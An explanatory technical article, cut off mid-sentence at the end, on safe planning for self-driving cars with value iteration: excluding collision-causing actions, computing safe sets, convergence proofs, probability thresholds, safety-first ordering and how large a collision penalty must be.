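# Removing collision-causing actions from value iteration

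## Markov decision processes, value iteration and the problem of collisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each step, a planner picks an action, which leads with some probability to a new situation, where the planner chooses again. Value iteration is an algorithm that finds the best course of action in such a model. Both come from the work of the American mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s. Engineers now use them to plan the movements of self-driving cars and aircraft.

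Ordinary value iteration treats a collision as one more outcome with a numerical value, so it can choose an action that causes a collision if that makes the trip faster. One way to prevent this is to remove every action that causes a collision before the planner compares the rest. De Moura, Chatila and colleagues proposed the idea in this form in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (2020), for the French research project AVEthics.

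### The parts of the model

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow street, blocking a self-driving car's lane and its view of oncoming traffic. The car can wait until the van leaves, or pull out and pass it blind.

A *state* is everything the planner takes into account about the situation at one moment. This example needs only three states: behind the van, past the van, and crashed. It ends when the car reaches either of the last two. A working planner needs more detail. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes a car by five numbers: its two position coordinates, direction, speed and steering angle.

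An *action* is something the car can do in a state, here wait or pull out. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. It depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there, which is what "Markov" means. If it matters that the van has already stood there for ten minutes, the designer has to include that time in the state.

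A *reward* is a positive or negative number assigned to what happens in one step. In this example, the reward is 10 for getting past the van, −1 for each step of waiting, and −10 for a crash.

| Action | What happens | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The van leaves and the car gets past | 0.2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Wait | The van stays | 0.8 | −1 |
| Pull out | The car gets past | 0.99 | 10 |
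| Pull out | The car hits an oncoming vehicle | 0.01 | −10 |

The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when a process has no fixed end. The textbook section *Decision Processes* gives an upper limit on this discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single reward, which is ten times that reward when γ = 0.9.

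A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the car starts there and follows the policy. In the street with the van, the policy "pull out" has an expected reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, which is also its value because no further rewards follow. The policy "wait until the van leaves" has an expected reward of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 per step, and after each step the car is still behind the van with probability 0.8. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives about 3.57.

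### The Bellman update

With two policies to compare, nobody needs an algorithm. With thousands of states the number of policies is astronomical, and value iteration avoids going through them. It starts from any guess at the values, usually zero everywhere, and then improves the guess by applying the *Bellman update* to every state:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

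Here s is the state, A the set of actions, R(s,a) the expected immediate reward of action a, and T(s′ | s,a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. For each action, the algorithm adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states that may follow, using the values from the previous round. It keeps the largest sum as the new value of s. Information about a distant reward or crash moves back one step per round to the states that lead to it.

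Repeated updates bring the values arbitrarily close to the optimal ones. In practice, the algorithm stops when the largest change in a round falls below some threshold. The textbook chapter *Exact Solution Methods* gives an error bound of δγ/(1 − γ) for every value if none changed by more than δ in the last round. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, every value is within 0.09 of the optimum.

The planner then reads the policy off the values. In each state it takes the action that achieves the maximum:

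$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

In the van example, the first round gives 1 for waiting and 9.8 for pulling out, so the state behind the van gets the value 9.8. In the second round, the value of waiting rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 9.8, or about 8.06, because the car could wait one step and then pull out. Pulling out still gives 9.8, so the values have settled and the policy is to pass the van blind.

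### Why the planner accepts the crash

That calculation is correct. Waiting is perfectly safe in the model and eventually gets the car past the van. But the risk of a crash subtracts only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, while the delay subtracts several. The algorithm adds both on the same scale, so the time saved outweighs the risk of a crash.

Discounting can further favour fast driving over avoiding collisions. At γ = 0.9, a crash twenty steps ahead counts for about 12 per cent of its penalty, while the time gained immediately by driving fast counts in full.

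*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in published work on reinforcement learning for driving, where planners learn by trial and error. It compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the car that crashed the higher score.

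Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before driving earned no more reward than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still earn at least as much as a parked one. They left out discounting, and the reward functions are several years old. One of the nine also came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. Still, seven failures out of nine is a poor result on a test that takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

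Giving collisions a finite penalty remains common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes driving rewards that scale the penalty by who or what the car hits, and recommends also accounting for the speed at impact. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets the reward for reaching the destination at 25, the penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at 15. If we leave out the smaller rewards for speed and progress and any other safeguards, a drive with a 60 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 40 per cent chance of reaching the destination has an expected score of 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, compared with zero for staying still.

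### Penalty and exclusion

There are two remedies. A *penalty* is a negative reward for a collision, meant to be large enough to outweigh whatever the collision would gain. *Exclusion* removes collision-causing actions from the *admissible set*, the set of actions the planner may choose from in a given state. The planner can still choose a penalized action if the other rewards for it are large enough, which exclusion makes impossible.

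*Exact Solution Methods* uses a penalty in its own example of two aircraft on converging paths. A collision brings a large negative reward, and climbing or descending brings a small one. The relative sizes of these penalties determine when the aircraft should maneuver: early enough to be safe, but not so early that it keeps avoiding traffic that would have missed it anyway. A designer who wants this balance has good reason to penalize both collisions and maneuvers.

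The right crash penalty is hard to choose. In the street with the van, a penalty of 1,000 is enough to make the car wait. Pulling out is now worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, which is less than waiting is worth, and the value of the state behind the van rises over successive rounds from 1 to 1.72 to 2.24 and on towards 3.57. Any penalty above about 633 would have been enough. If the street is quieter, so that pulling out leads to a crash once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred, the penalty must exceed about 6,400 to keep the car waiting. The penalty has to be larger when crashes are rarer, so the designer must know the probability of a crash before choosing it.

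*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers how large the penalty for an accident must be. Suppose every accident-free trip scores between −1 and 1, and a trip with an accident scores −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected score by p × r. When that product is tiny, a learner may prefer reckless overtaking to careful driving, because reckless driving completes more overtakes. To hold the probability of an accident below p, the designer has to set r far above 1/p. For a target of one accident in a billion trips, r must be far more than a billion.

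A penalty of that size does little harm to value iteration, which computes the average exactly from known probabilities. But a system that learns from sampled trips needs about 1/p trips on average to see a single accident, and the enormous penalty then outweighs everything else in its estimates. Knox and colleagues discuss another objection to heavy penalties, which is that a system that crashes often early in training may learn that the best policy is never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead took safety out of the reward altogether. A learned component chooses a goal for the car, such as a target speed or a gap to merge into, and a conventional planner then looks for a path toward that goal that satisfies fixed safety constraints.

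Excluding actions requires no collision penalty, but the result depends on where in the algorithm they are excluded. A simple method is to run the ordinary algorithm and block forbidden actions only at the end, when the planner reads off the policy. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which this method misses the best permitted route. A car first chooses between two roads. The upper road later forks into a branch that earns 3 but passes through a forbidden state, and a permitted branch that earns 1. The lower road earns 2 and is permitted all the way. The ordinary algorithm values the upper road at 3, so the car takes it, but the block then forces it onto the branch that earns 1. If the algorithm instead takes the maximum in each update over permitted actions only, it values the upper road at 1, and the car takes the lower road and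 earns 2.

Their method is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the same kind of values from experience instead of computing them from known probabilities. They also compared it with ordinary Q-learning under the harshest possible penalty, a reward of minus infinity for entering a forbidden state. Both approaches aim at the same policy in that case. The version with exclusion, which never had to learn that the forbidden branches were bad, reached that policy with 25 per cent fewer samples when the map had one distracting branch and up to 90 per cent fewer when it had ten.

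### When no safe action is left

Removing only the actions that cause a collision in the next step does not prevent later collisions. Suppose a car is travelling at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour, with a wall across the road 30 metres ahead and no room to swerve. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop. Braking for the next half-second causes no collision, so this action is not removed, but the car will hit the wall whatever it does.

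This is an *unsafe state*, a state in which no collision has happened yet but every course of action leads to one. Roboticists call it an "inevitable collision state", and *Inevitable collision states* defines the term for both fixed and moving obstacles. The *safe set*, or viability kernel, contains all the states from which a collision can be avoided forever. It shrinks quickly as speed increases. At half the speed, the same car would stop in 14 metres instead of 56, and *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning, likewise shows the unsafe region growing with the square of the speed. A vehicle that could stop instantly would have no unsafe states in front of a fixed obstacle.

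Suppose the planner checks only one half-second step ahead. It finds braking admissible both at the start and half a second later. After one full second, the car is 5.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 21 metres per second, so every action leads to a crash within the next step. The car has reached a *dilemma state*, in which exclusion leaves no admissible action. The car was unsafe from the start, but the planner could not detect this because its *horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead, was too short.

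In a dilemma state every action causes a collision, so the maximum in the Bellman update is over an empty set and the algorithm has no action to return. The designer has to add a *fallback rule* to choose an action in these states. A penalty-based planner doesn't need one because it chooses the crash with the lowest penalty. Whoever set the penalties has therefore already decided whom the car will hit, perhaps without having thought about it.

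Anyone who builds a planner on exclusion therefore has to settle which actions it removes, what it can still guarantee, and who decides what to do when no actions are left. Choosing what to remove is already awkward in the van example, because a rule that bans every action with any chance of a collision would ban pulling out, which causes a crash only once in a hundred times. On a real road the same rule would also ban waiting, because someone might run into the car from behind. Any guarantee holds only within the planner's horizon, and only if its predictions of what other road users will do are right. The choice between one crash and another may fall to an engineer, an ethical theory written into the software, or the law.

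## A small road example: what removing actions does to the policy and to convergence

A model with three decision points shows how much a planner has to remove. In state A, a car approaches an obstruction. It can keep its speed, which leads to B, or brake, which leads to C. In B, the car is so close and so fast that every action ends in a collision. In C, it is slow enough to pass the obstruction and reach its goal, but it will collide if it accelerates.

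| State | Action | Leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep speed | B | −1 |
| A | Brake | C | −3 |
| B | Any | Collision | 0 |
| C | Proceed | Goal | −2 |
| C | Accelerate | Collision | 0 |

The negative rewards represent drawbacks such as lost time and discomfort. The goal and the collision both end the run and have value 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A collision carries no penalty, so only removing the actions that cause it can prevent it.

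### No removal, one-step removal and repeated removal

Without any removal, B is worth 0 because every action there ends the run with a reward of 0. C is also worth 0, because accelerating into the obstruction scores 0 and proceeding scores −2. At A, keeping speed scores −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 and braking scores −3. The car therefore keeps its speed and crashes, because every further step of the journey has a negative reward and crashing ends the run with the smallest total penalty.

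Now suppose the planner removes only the actions that collide at the next step. This removes accelerating at C, so C is worth −2. It also removes every action at B, which makes B a dilemma state. A program that skips such states would leave B at its starting value of 0. Keeping speed at A remains admissible, because it leads to B and B is not a collision. Its value is still −1, while the value of braking is now −3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −4.8, so the car keeps its speed and enters B, where every action causes a collision. One-step removal corrects the policy at C, which the car never reaches, but not at A.

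*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) warns more generally that a rule that avoids failure only one step at a time can become impossible to obey.

The cure is to treat B as if it were itself a collision. Keeping speed at A then leads somewhere forbidden, so the planner removes that action as well. Only braking is left, and A is worth −4.8. (A penalty of more than about 4.2 for each collision would also have made the car brake.)

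For a model of any size, the procedure is:

1. Mark all collision states as forbidden.
2. In every unmarked state, delete each action that has any chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that now has no actions left. The goal is exempt, since the run is over there.
4. If step 3 marked anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) alternates the same two trimming steps, first on state-action pairs and then on states. In the road example, the first round deletes all actions at B and the accelerate action at C, and marks B. The second round deletes the keep-speed action at A. Braking is still available at A, so no new state is marked and the procedure stops.

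The procedure stops after at most n rounds, where n is the number of states in which the car has a decision to make. Every round except the last marks at least one new state. If the procedure eventually marks all n states, it does so within n rounds and has nothing left to check. If at least one state is never marked, at most n − 1 rounds can mark something, and one more round finds nothing to mark. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) uses the same counting argument for removal on finite sets in general.

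The surviving states form the largest safe set. If the car always has an action that keeps it inside some collection of states, the first round cannot mark any state in that collection, because none of those actions leads to a collision. The second round cannot either, because none of them leads to a state marked in the first. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the whole collection survives.

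Stopping the procedure early is dangerous because k rounds find only the states from which a collision is unavoidable within k steps. In the previous section's example of a car heading for a wall, with half-second steps, the starting state is removed only in the third round. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls the states left after k rounds the viability kernel "until time k", and notes that this set contains the true kernel and shrinks towards it as k grows. A planner that looks k steps ahead in effect stops after k rounds, so it counts too many states as safe.

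Real positions and speeds are continuous, so a planner has to divide them into a grid before it can remove anything. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) relies on the finite grid to ensure that its removal procedure ends. But the grid also introduces errors. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the standard grid method, due to Saint-Pierre, and notes that its result generally includes some states outside the true safe set, though fewer as the grid becomes finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) likewise warns that such methods may classify unsafe states as safe. The proof that removal finds the safe set applies only to the grid, so on a real road the planner could classify a car as able to stop when it can't.

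### The restricted Bellman update

Once removal has finished, each remaining state s has an admissible set, written A_adm(s). The restricted Bellman update is the ordinary one with the maximum taken over that set:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{adm}}(s)}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

If all values start at zero, the first round gives −2 for C and −3 for A. The second round gives −3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −4.8 for A, and the third changes nothing.

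Dynamic programming textbooks normally let the set of feasible actions depend on the state. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) writes the Bellman equation this way from the start. Forbidding a swerve is mathematically the same kind of constraint as not letting an investor spend money they do not have.

Why do the values settle? Take two tables of values, V and W, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Suppose a is the best admissible action in state s according to V. If we score the same action with W instead, the reward is unchanged and the average future value changes by at most d, so the score changes by at most γd. The best score under W is at least as high as the score of a under W. Writing F for the restricted update, we therefore have

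$$(FV)(s) \le (FW)(s) + \gamma d$$

Swapping V and W gives the same inequality the other way round. One update therefore leaves the tables at most γd apart in every state:

$$\max_s |(FV)(s) - (FW)(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|$$

Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. The proof requires a best action a, so the admissible set cannot be empty. It also uses that action's score under both V and W, so the set must be fixed in advance and be the same for both tables. The proof requires nothing else of the set, and removing actions does not change the factor γ. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives essentially this proof for feasible sets that vary from state to state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a similar result for its "safe Bellman operator", which chooses among the feasible policies in each state.

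A contraction leaves exactly one table unchanged. If it left two unchanged, it would also have to bring them closer together, which is impossible. Value iteration converges to this table from any finite starting table. When γ = 0.9, each round reduces the remaining distance by at least a tenth, so less than 1 per cent of the original distance is left after 44 rounds.

The limit, V*, is also the best that any permitted policy can achieve. If we start from the values of a permitted policy and apply the restricted update, no value falls, because the policy's own action is among those the update compares. Higher inputs never give lower outputs, so no value falls in later rounds either. The values converge to V*, so no permitted policy can be worth more than V*. The policy that takes the maximising action in each state is worth exactly V*. Evaluating it means applying the restricted update with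 only that action allowed in each state. This update has only one limit, which must be V* because the update leaves V* unchanged.

If both algorithms start from the same table, the restricted values are never higher than the unrestricted ones, after any round or in the limit, because a maximum over fewer actions cannot be larger. In the road example, the value of A falls from −1 to −4.8. This drop of 3.8 is the value lost by avoiding collisions in this model, where the rewards include no penalty for the crash itself.

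Every permitted run ends within two steps, so two updates remove any error in the starting values, even without discounting (γ = 1). *Dynamic Programming* calls an update "eventually contracting" if repeating it some fixed number of times gives a contraction, and shows that this is enough for convergence from any starting values.

### Empty sets and infinite values

One-step removal left B with no admissible action, so the designer has to assign B a value, which acts as a hidden penalty. With B at 0, the car drives into it. A programmer who initialises the value table with zeros makes this choice without noticing. With B at −5, keeping speed scores −1 − 4.5 = −5.5, so the car brakes.

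The maximum of an empty set is, by the usual convention, minus infinity. In the road example, the first round therefore sets the value of B to minus infinity. The second round gives keeping speed at A the same value, so braking becomes the best action there, with a value of −4.8. With this convention, value iteration has the same effect as repeatedly removing actions.

But the convergence proof no longer applies, because it uses the distance between two tables, and subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity is undefined. In standard computer arithmetic the result is "not a number", which breaks the test for when to stop. Multiplying an infinite value by a transition probability of zero causes the same problem.

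The limit is also no longer unique. Suppose a car can wait safely for a reward of −1 per step. Its value must satisfy V = −1 + 0.9V, and both −10 and minus infinity do. Value iteration converges to −10 from any finite starting value but stays at minus infinity if it starts there.

Infinite costs cause a different failure in models without discounting. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), Kolobov, Mausam and Weld study planners that minimise the total cost of reaching a goal. They call a state a dead end if the goal can't be reached from it. A dead end's cost grows without limit as value iteration repeats, so value iteration over the whole state space never converges, and they knew of no general way to detect which costs were diverging.

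A third convention gives forbidden actions a value of zero. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use it in a learning system and prove that their update is a contraction with the usual discount factor, but they assume that no reward is negative. In the road example, accelerating at C would score 0 against −2 for proceeding, which makes C worth 0. At A, keeping speed would then score 0 against −3 for braking. A planner that relied on the values alone would choose the forbidden action in both states. (Their system also has a safety check that replaces rejected actions.) Adding 3 to every reward would make them all non-negative, but it would also reward the car for every extra step on the road.

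It is cleaner to run repeated removal first, discard the marked states, and apply value iteration to what remains. Every remaining state then has at least one action, and the remaining actions lead only to remaining states or the goal. Massiani and colleagues likewise describe the constrained problem as essentially an ordinary MDP inside the viability kernel. Their analysis assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

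### Sets that change and fallback rules

The admissible sets may also change during value iteration, for instance because the planner is still learning which actions are safe. If they stop changing after some number of rounds, value iteration still converges, because the values at that point act as a new starting table and the contraction applies from then on. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a version of this for a system that learns its values and its safety estimates at the same time.

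If the admissible sets keep changing, the values may never converge. Suppose the set at A alternates between only braking and only keeping speed, and B has value 0. Once C has reached −2, the value of A alternates forever between −4.8 and −1. Each update is a contraction, but the two updates have different fixed points.

The same distinction determines which fallback rules are harmless. If the designer fixes the rule in advance, such as "at B, brake as hard as possible", B has one admissible action and the proof still holds without changes. The rule can be complex, as long as it depends on the state and not on the values still being computed.

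Value iteration can fail to converge if the fallback depends on the current values. Suppose the car at B can either coast into the obstruction for a reward of 0 or make an emergency manoeuvre that has a reward of −3 and still ends in a collision. The fallback is the manoeuvre when the current value of A is above −2, and coasting otherwise. If the planner has used only one-step removal, keeping speed at A is still admissible. Starting from a table of zeros, the value of A is then −1, −3.7, −3.7, −1, −1, −3.7, −3.7 and so on, repeating without ever converging.

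No table of values is consistent with this rule. If A is worth more than −2, the rule sets B to −3, which makes A worth −3.7. If A is worth −2 or less, the rule sets B to 0, which makes A worth −1. The example is artificial, but a rule that switches at a threshold in the values is easy to write. A rule can depend on the values and still converge. For example, picking the fallback action with the highest current value converges because it is another maximum over a fixed set.

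Repeated removal would have prevented the cycle at A, because the value of A would no longer have depended on B. It is also needed for safety, even when value iteration converges. For example, with a fixed fallback worth 0 at B and one-step removal at A, value iteration converges to a policy that drives into the obstruction.

### When braking can fail

So far every action has had one certain outcome. Now suppose the brakes at A fail 1 time in 100, and the car ends up at B when they do. Braking is still much safer than keeping speed, which always leads to B.

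Repeated removal treats the two actions at A alike. The first round marks B. The second deletes both actions at A, since both may lead to B, and marks A. The third removes nothing more, leaving C as the only unmarked state. The planner then has no admissible action at A, even though one of the two is 99 per cent safe.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, show that a state survives repeated removal exactly when some policy avoids the bad states from there with probability 1. The procedure therefore removes a state with at best a 99 per cent chance of staying safe, just as it removes one with no chance.

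Giving B a value of minus infinity fails in the same way. Even a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so braking and keeping speed have the same value. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with climbing Mount Everest. If death is an infinite loss and every route carries some risk of death, every plan has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to choose between them.

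Both repairs begin by calculating how safe each action is. Let P(s) be the best achievable probability of never colliding from state s. It satisfies an equation like Bellman's, but without rewards or discounting:

$$P(s) = \max_{a}\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,P(s')$$

Collisions have P = 0 and the goal has P = 1. The sum inside the maximum is the safety of action a if the car behaves as safely as possible afterwards. At A in the example, keeping speed has safety 0 and braking has safety 0.99.

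We leave out the discount because a crash in an hour counts as much as a crash now. Without it, the update for P is no longer a contraction, and the equation can have several solutions. For example, if the car can safely stand still, any value of P satisfies the equation. Value iteration therefore has to start with P = 1 everywhere except at collisions. After k rounds, it gives the best chance of avoiding a collision for k steps, and these probabilities fall towards the correct value as k grows.

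### A probability threshold

One repair is to allow every action whose safety exceeds some threshold λ and choose among them by reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) build a planner that uses this rule and falls back on the safest action when none qualifies. Their inequality is strict, so λ = 0.99 would exclude braking at A and λ = 0.98 would allow it. The planner can calculate the sets of allowed actions before using any rewards, so the convergence proof still holds.

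A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose a road has ten stretches, and on each the car can either drive slowly without risk or drive faster with a 1 per cent chance of a crash. The fast action has a safety of 0.99 at every stretch, because safety is calculated on the assumption that the car will drive slowly from then on. With λ = 0.98, the planner therefore allows the fast action every time. If the car drives fast on all ten stretches, its chance of getting through is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, far below the 98 per cent that the designer may have had in mind.

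Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this by giving each step its own risk limit and requiring the limits to add up to no more than the budget for the whole run. A total budget of 2 per cent over ten steps might be split evenly into 0.2 per cent per step, which would rule out fast driving on every stretch, even though one fast stretch would use only half the budget. They note that an even split is typically too cautious.

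### Safety first, reward second

The other repair uses no threshold. The planner first finds the highest achievable probability of safety, then chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that achieve it. This ordering is *lexicographic*, like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

In the first stage, the planner keeps only the actions that attain the maximum in the equation for P. At A, this leaves only braking. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that any policy built from these locally safest actions is also the safest overall, so the planner can remove actions one state at a time.

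In the second stage, the restricted Bellman update gives a misleading result if a collision is still worth 0. Braking at A then scores −3 + 0.9 × (0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 0) = −4.782, slightly better than the −4.8 it scored with perfect brakes. The faulty brakes raise the value because a car that crashes avoids the negative rewards of the rest of the journey.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, and before them Kolobov and colleagues, avoid this by maximising reward only over the runs that turn out well. They replace each transition probability by its probability given that the run succeeds. For safety this is

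$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{P(s')}{P(s)}$$

For the actions that remain after the first stage, these new probabilities again add up to 1. At A, the probability of reaching C after braking becomes 0.99 × 1 / 0.99 = 1, and the probability of reaching B becomes 0. Braking is worth −4.8 again. The second stage is an ordinary discounted problem with fixed, non-empty action sets, so it converges as before. It doesn't cover B, because P = 0 there and there are no safe runs to average over. A car that ends up at B still needs a fallback rule.

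*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives this ordering from an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every option without it. The paper shows that a single reward number cannot in general express this preference, but two numbers compared in order can. It also shows that there is still an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state and is best from every starting state. By contrast, when reward is maximised subject to a limit on expected risk, the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

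So far, the two repairs give the same result for A. To distinguish them, we can add a third action, gentle braking, which has a cost of 2 instead of 3 but fails 1.5% of the time.

| Action at A | Reward | Safety | Strict exclusion | Threshold 0.98 | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | 0 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Brake gently | −2 | 0.985 | Removed | Chosen | Removed |
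| Brake | −3 | 0.99 | Removed | Admitted | Chosen |

The threshold planner accepts one extra crash in 200 to save a point of reward. The safety-first planner would reject that trade even for a million points, or if the difference in risk were only one in a billion. No model of traffic is that accurate, so the planner would then be ranking actions by errors in its estimates. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that their ordering suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They mention an earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each objective. With a slack of 0.01, gentle braking would qualify again, and the admissible set would never be empty because it always includes the safest action. But the extra risk that slack allows adds up over a trip, as it does with a threshold.

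Putting collision avoidance first can also keep a parked car from ever setting off. If standing still is even slightly safer than driving, the first stage removes driving, whatever the reward for arriving. Kolobov and colleagues instead maximise the probability of reaching the goal, so a car that never leaves counts as a failure. Removing actions is harder under this objective, because choosing the best action at each step no longer guarantees the best policy. An action that goes round in circles may preserve the chance of reaching the goal at every step, yet a car that keeps taking it never gets there.

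Busatto-Gaston and colleagues measured how much time a planner can waste if it maximises only the probability of reaching the goal. They simulated a robot crossing slippery ice with holes in it, on 100 random layouts. Their two-stage method and a standard verification tool both found policies with the best possible chance of success. In 69 of the layouts, the tool's policy took at least ten times as many steps on average as theirs, because its objective didn't account for the number of steps.

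For driving, the threshold seems the more workable fix if the designer budgets the risk over the whole trip. Both methods fail on an endless drive if every step carries even a tiny unavoidable risk, because the chance of never colliding is then zero under every policy. No action meets any threshold, and all actions tie for safest. The planner therefore has to calculate safety over a trip or a fixed number of steps.

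## Penalising collisions instead: when a finite penalty is enough

Repeated removal has to find the whole safe set before the planner can start. A penalty is a single number that any value iteration program can include in the reward, but choosing that number is the hard part. Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that if every action has one certain outcome, there is always a finite penalty that makes the planner behave as if the unsafe actions did not exist, and that any larger penalty does the same.

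### The constrained and the penalised problem

In the *constrained problem*, the planner looks for the highest discounted reward among the policies that never lead to a collision. The car starts in the safe set, so at least one such policy exists. In the *penalised problem* every policy is allowed, and the planner maximises

$$G - p\,\rho$$

where G is the discounted sum of rewards, p is the penalty and ρ is the *discounted risk*. If a policy leads to a collision t steps from now, ρ equals γ to the power t. If it never leads to one, ρ is zero. With γ = 0.9, a collision one step away has a discounted risk of 0.9, and one eleven steps away has a discounted risk of 0.31. Discounting shrinks the risk of a distant collision but never reduces it to zero, so a policy is safe exactly when its discounted risk is zero.

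Massiani and colleagues call the table of optimal values for the penalised problem a *safe value function* if every optimal policy for that problem is safe and also optimal for the constrained problem.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the model is deterministic, and that a car in an unsafe state can delay the collision for at most some number of steps T. The last condition always holds in a finite model, because a car that delayed the collision for more steps than there are states would have to visit some state twice. It could then repeat that loop forever without colliding, so its starting state would have been safe.

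In continuous models the condition can fail, because a car that starts just outside the safe set may take arbitrarily long to crash. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a defect of such models. They cite a model of landing honeybees in which the bees keep slowing down and never quite arrive, whereas real bees land because their legs reach the surface first.

Under these assumptions, every penalty above the following p* gives a safe value function:

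$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here R_U is the highest reward available in any unsafe state, and r_out is the highest reward for any action that starts or ends outside the safe set. r_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside it, and V_min is the lowest value of any safe state in the constrained problem.

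The proof compares an upper bound on the value of unsafe states with a lower bound on the value of safe ones. Outside the safe set, the car can collect at most R_U per step for a limited time before it incurs a discounted penalty of at least γ^T × p, so the upper bound falls without limit as p grows. Inside the safe set, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the lower bound, V_min, does not depend on p. Once p exceeds p*, the upper bound is so far below the lower bound that no single step's reward can make up the difference.

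For any policy that leaves the safe set, there is another that matches it until the last safe moment and stays safe from then on. The second policy scores higher, so the first cannot be optimal, and every optimal policy must be safe. For safe policies, ρ is zero and the penalised score equals the reward, so the best safe policy also solves the constrained problem. Raising p further lowers the values of unsafe states but does not change those of safe states.

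*VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, treats a ban on certain moves as the limit of ever larger penalties. The theorem shows that in a deterministic model, a finite penalty is enough.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the road example from the previous section, braking at A is worth −4.8. Keeping speed leads to B, where a collision is certain, and is now worth −1 − 0.9p. Braking is better once p exceeds 3.8/0.9, or about 4.22. At exactly that penalty the two actions tie, so a program may still choose to keep speed and drive into the obstruction, even though the value of A is correct. This is why the definition of a safe value function requires *every* optimal policy to be safe.

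Suppose the car rolls on for ten more steps after B, without any reward, before it hits the obstruction. Keeping speed is then worth −1 − 0.9¹¹ × p, and the threshold rises to 3.8/0.9¹¹, or about 12.1, because discounting shrinks the penalty over ten more steps. The effect is much stronger when the planner discounts heavily:

| Discount factor | Penalty needed, collision straight after B | Penalty needed, ten extra steps |
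|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.02 | 4.45 |
| 0.9 | 4.22 | 12.1 |
| 0.6 | 5.33 | 882 |

At γ = 0.9, the general formula from Massiani and colleagues gives a penalty p* nearly twice as large as the car needs. They apply the penalty one step later than we do here. Adjusted for that, p* is 8.13 without the extra steps and 23.3 with them. The formula compares the best reward anywhere outside the safe set with the worst reward inside it, even if the car never has to choose between the two.

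It is also hard to use. To find V_min, the designer has to solve the constrained problem, which is what the penalty was supposed to avoid. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a cruder bound that needs only the largest and smallest rewards and the number of steps H within which an unsafe action leads to a collision. They charge a penalty C in every step after the collision, forever, and require

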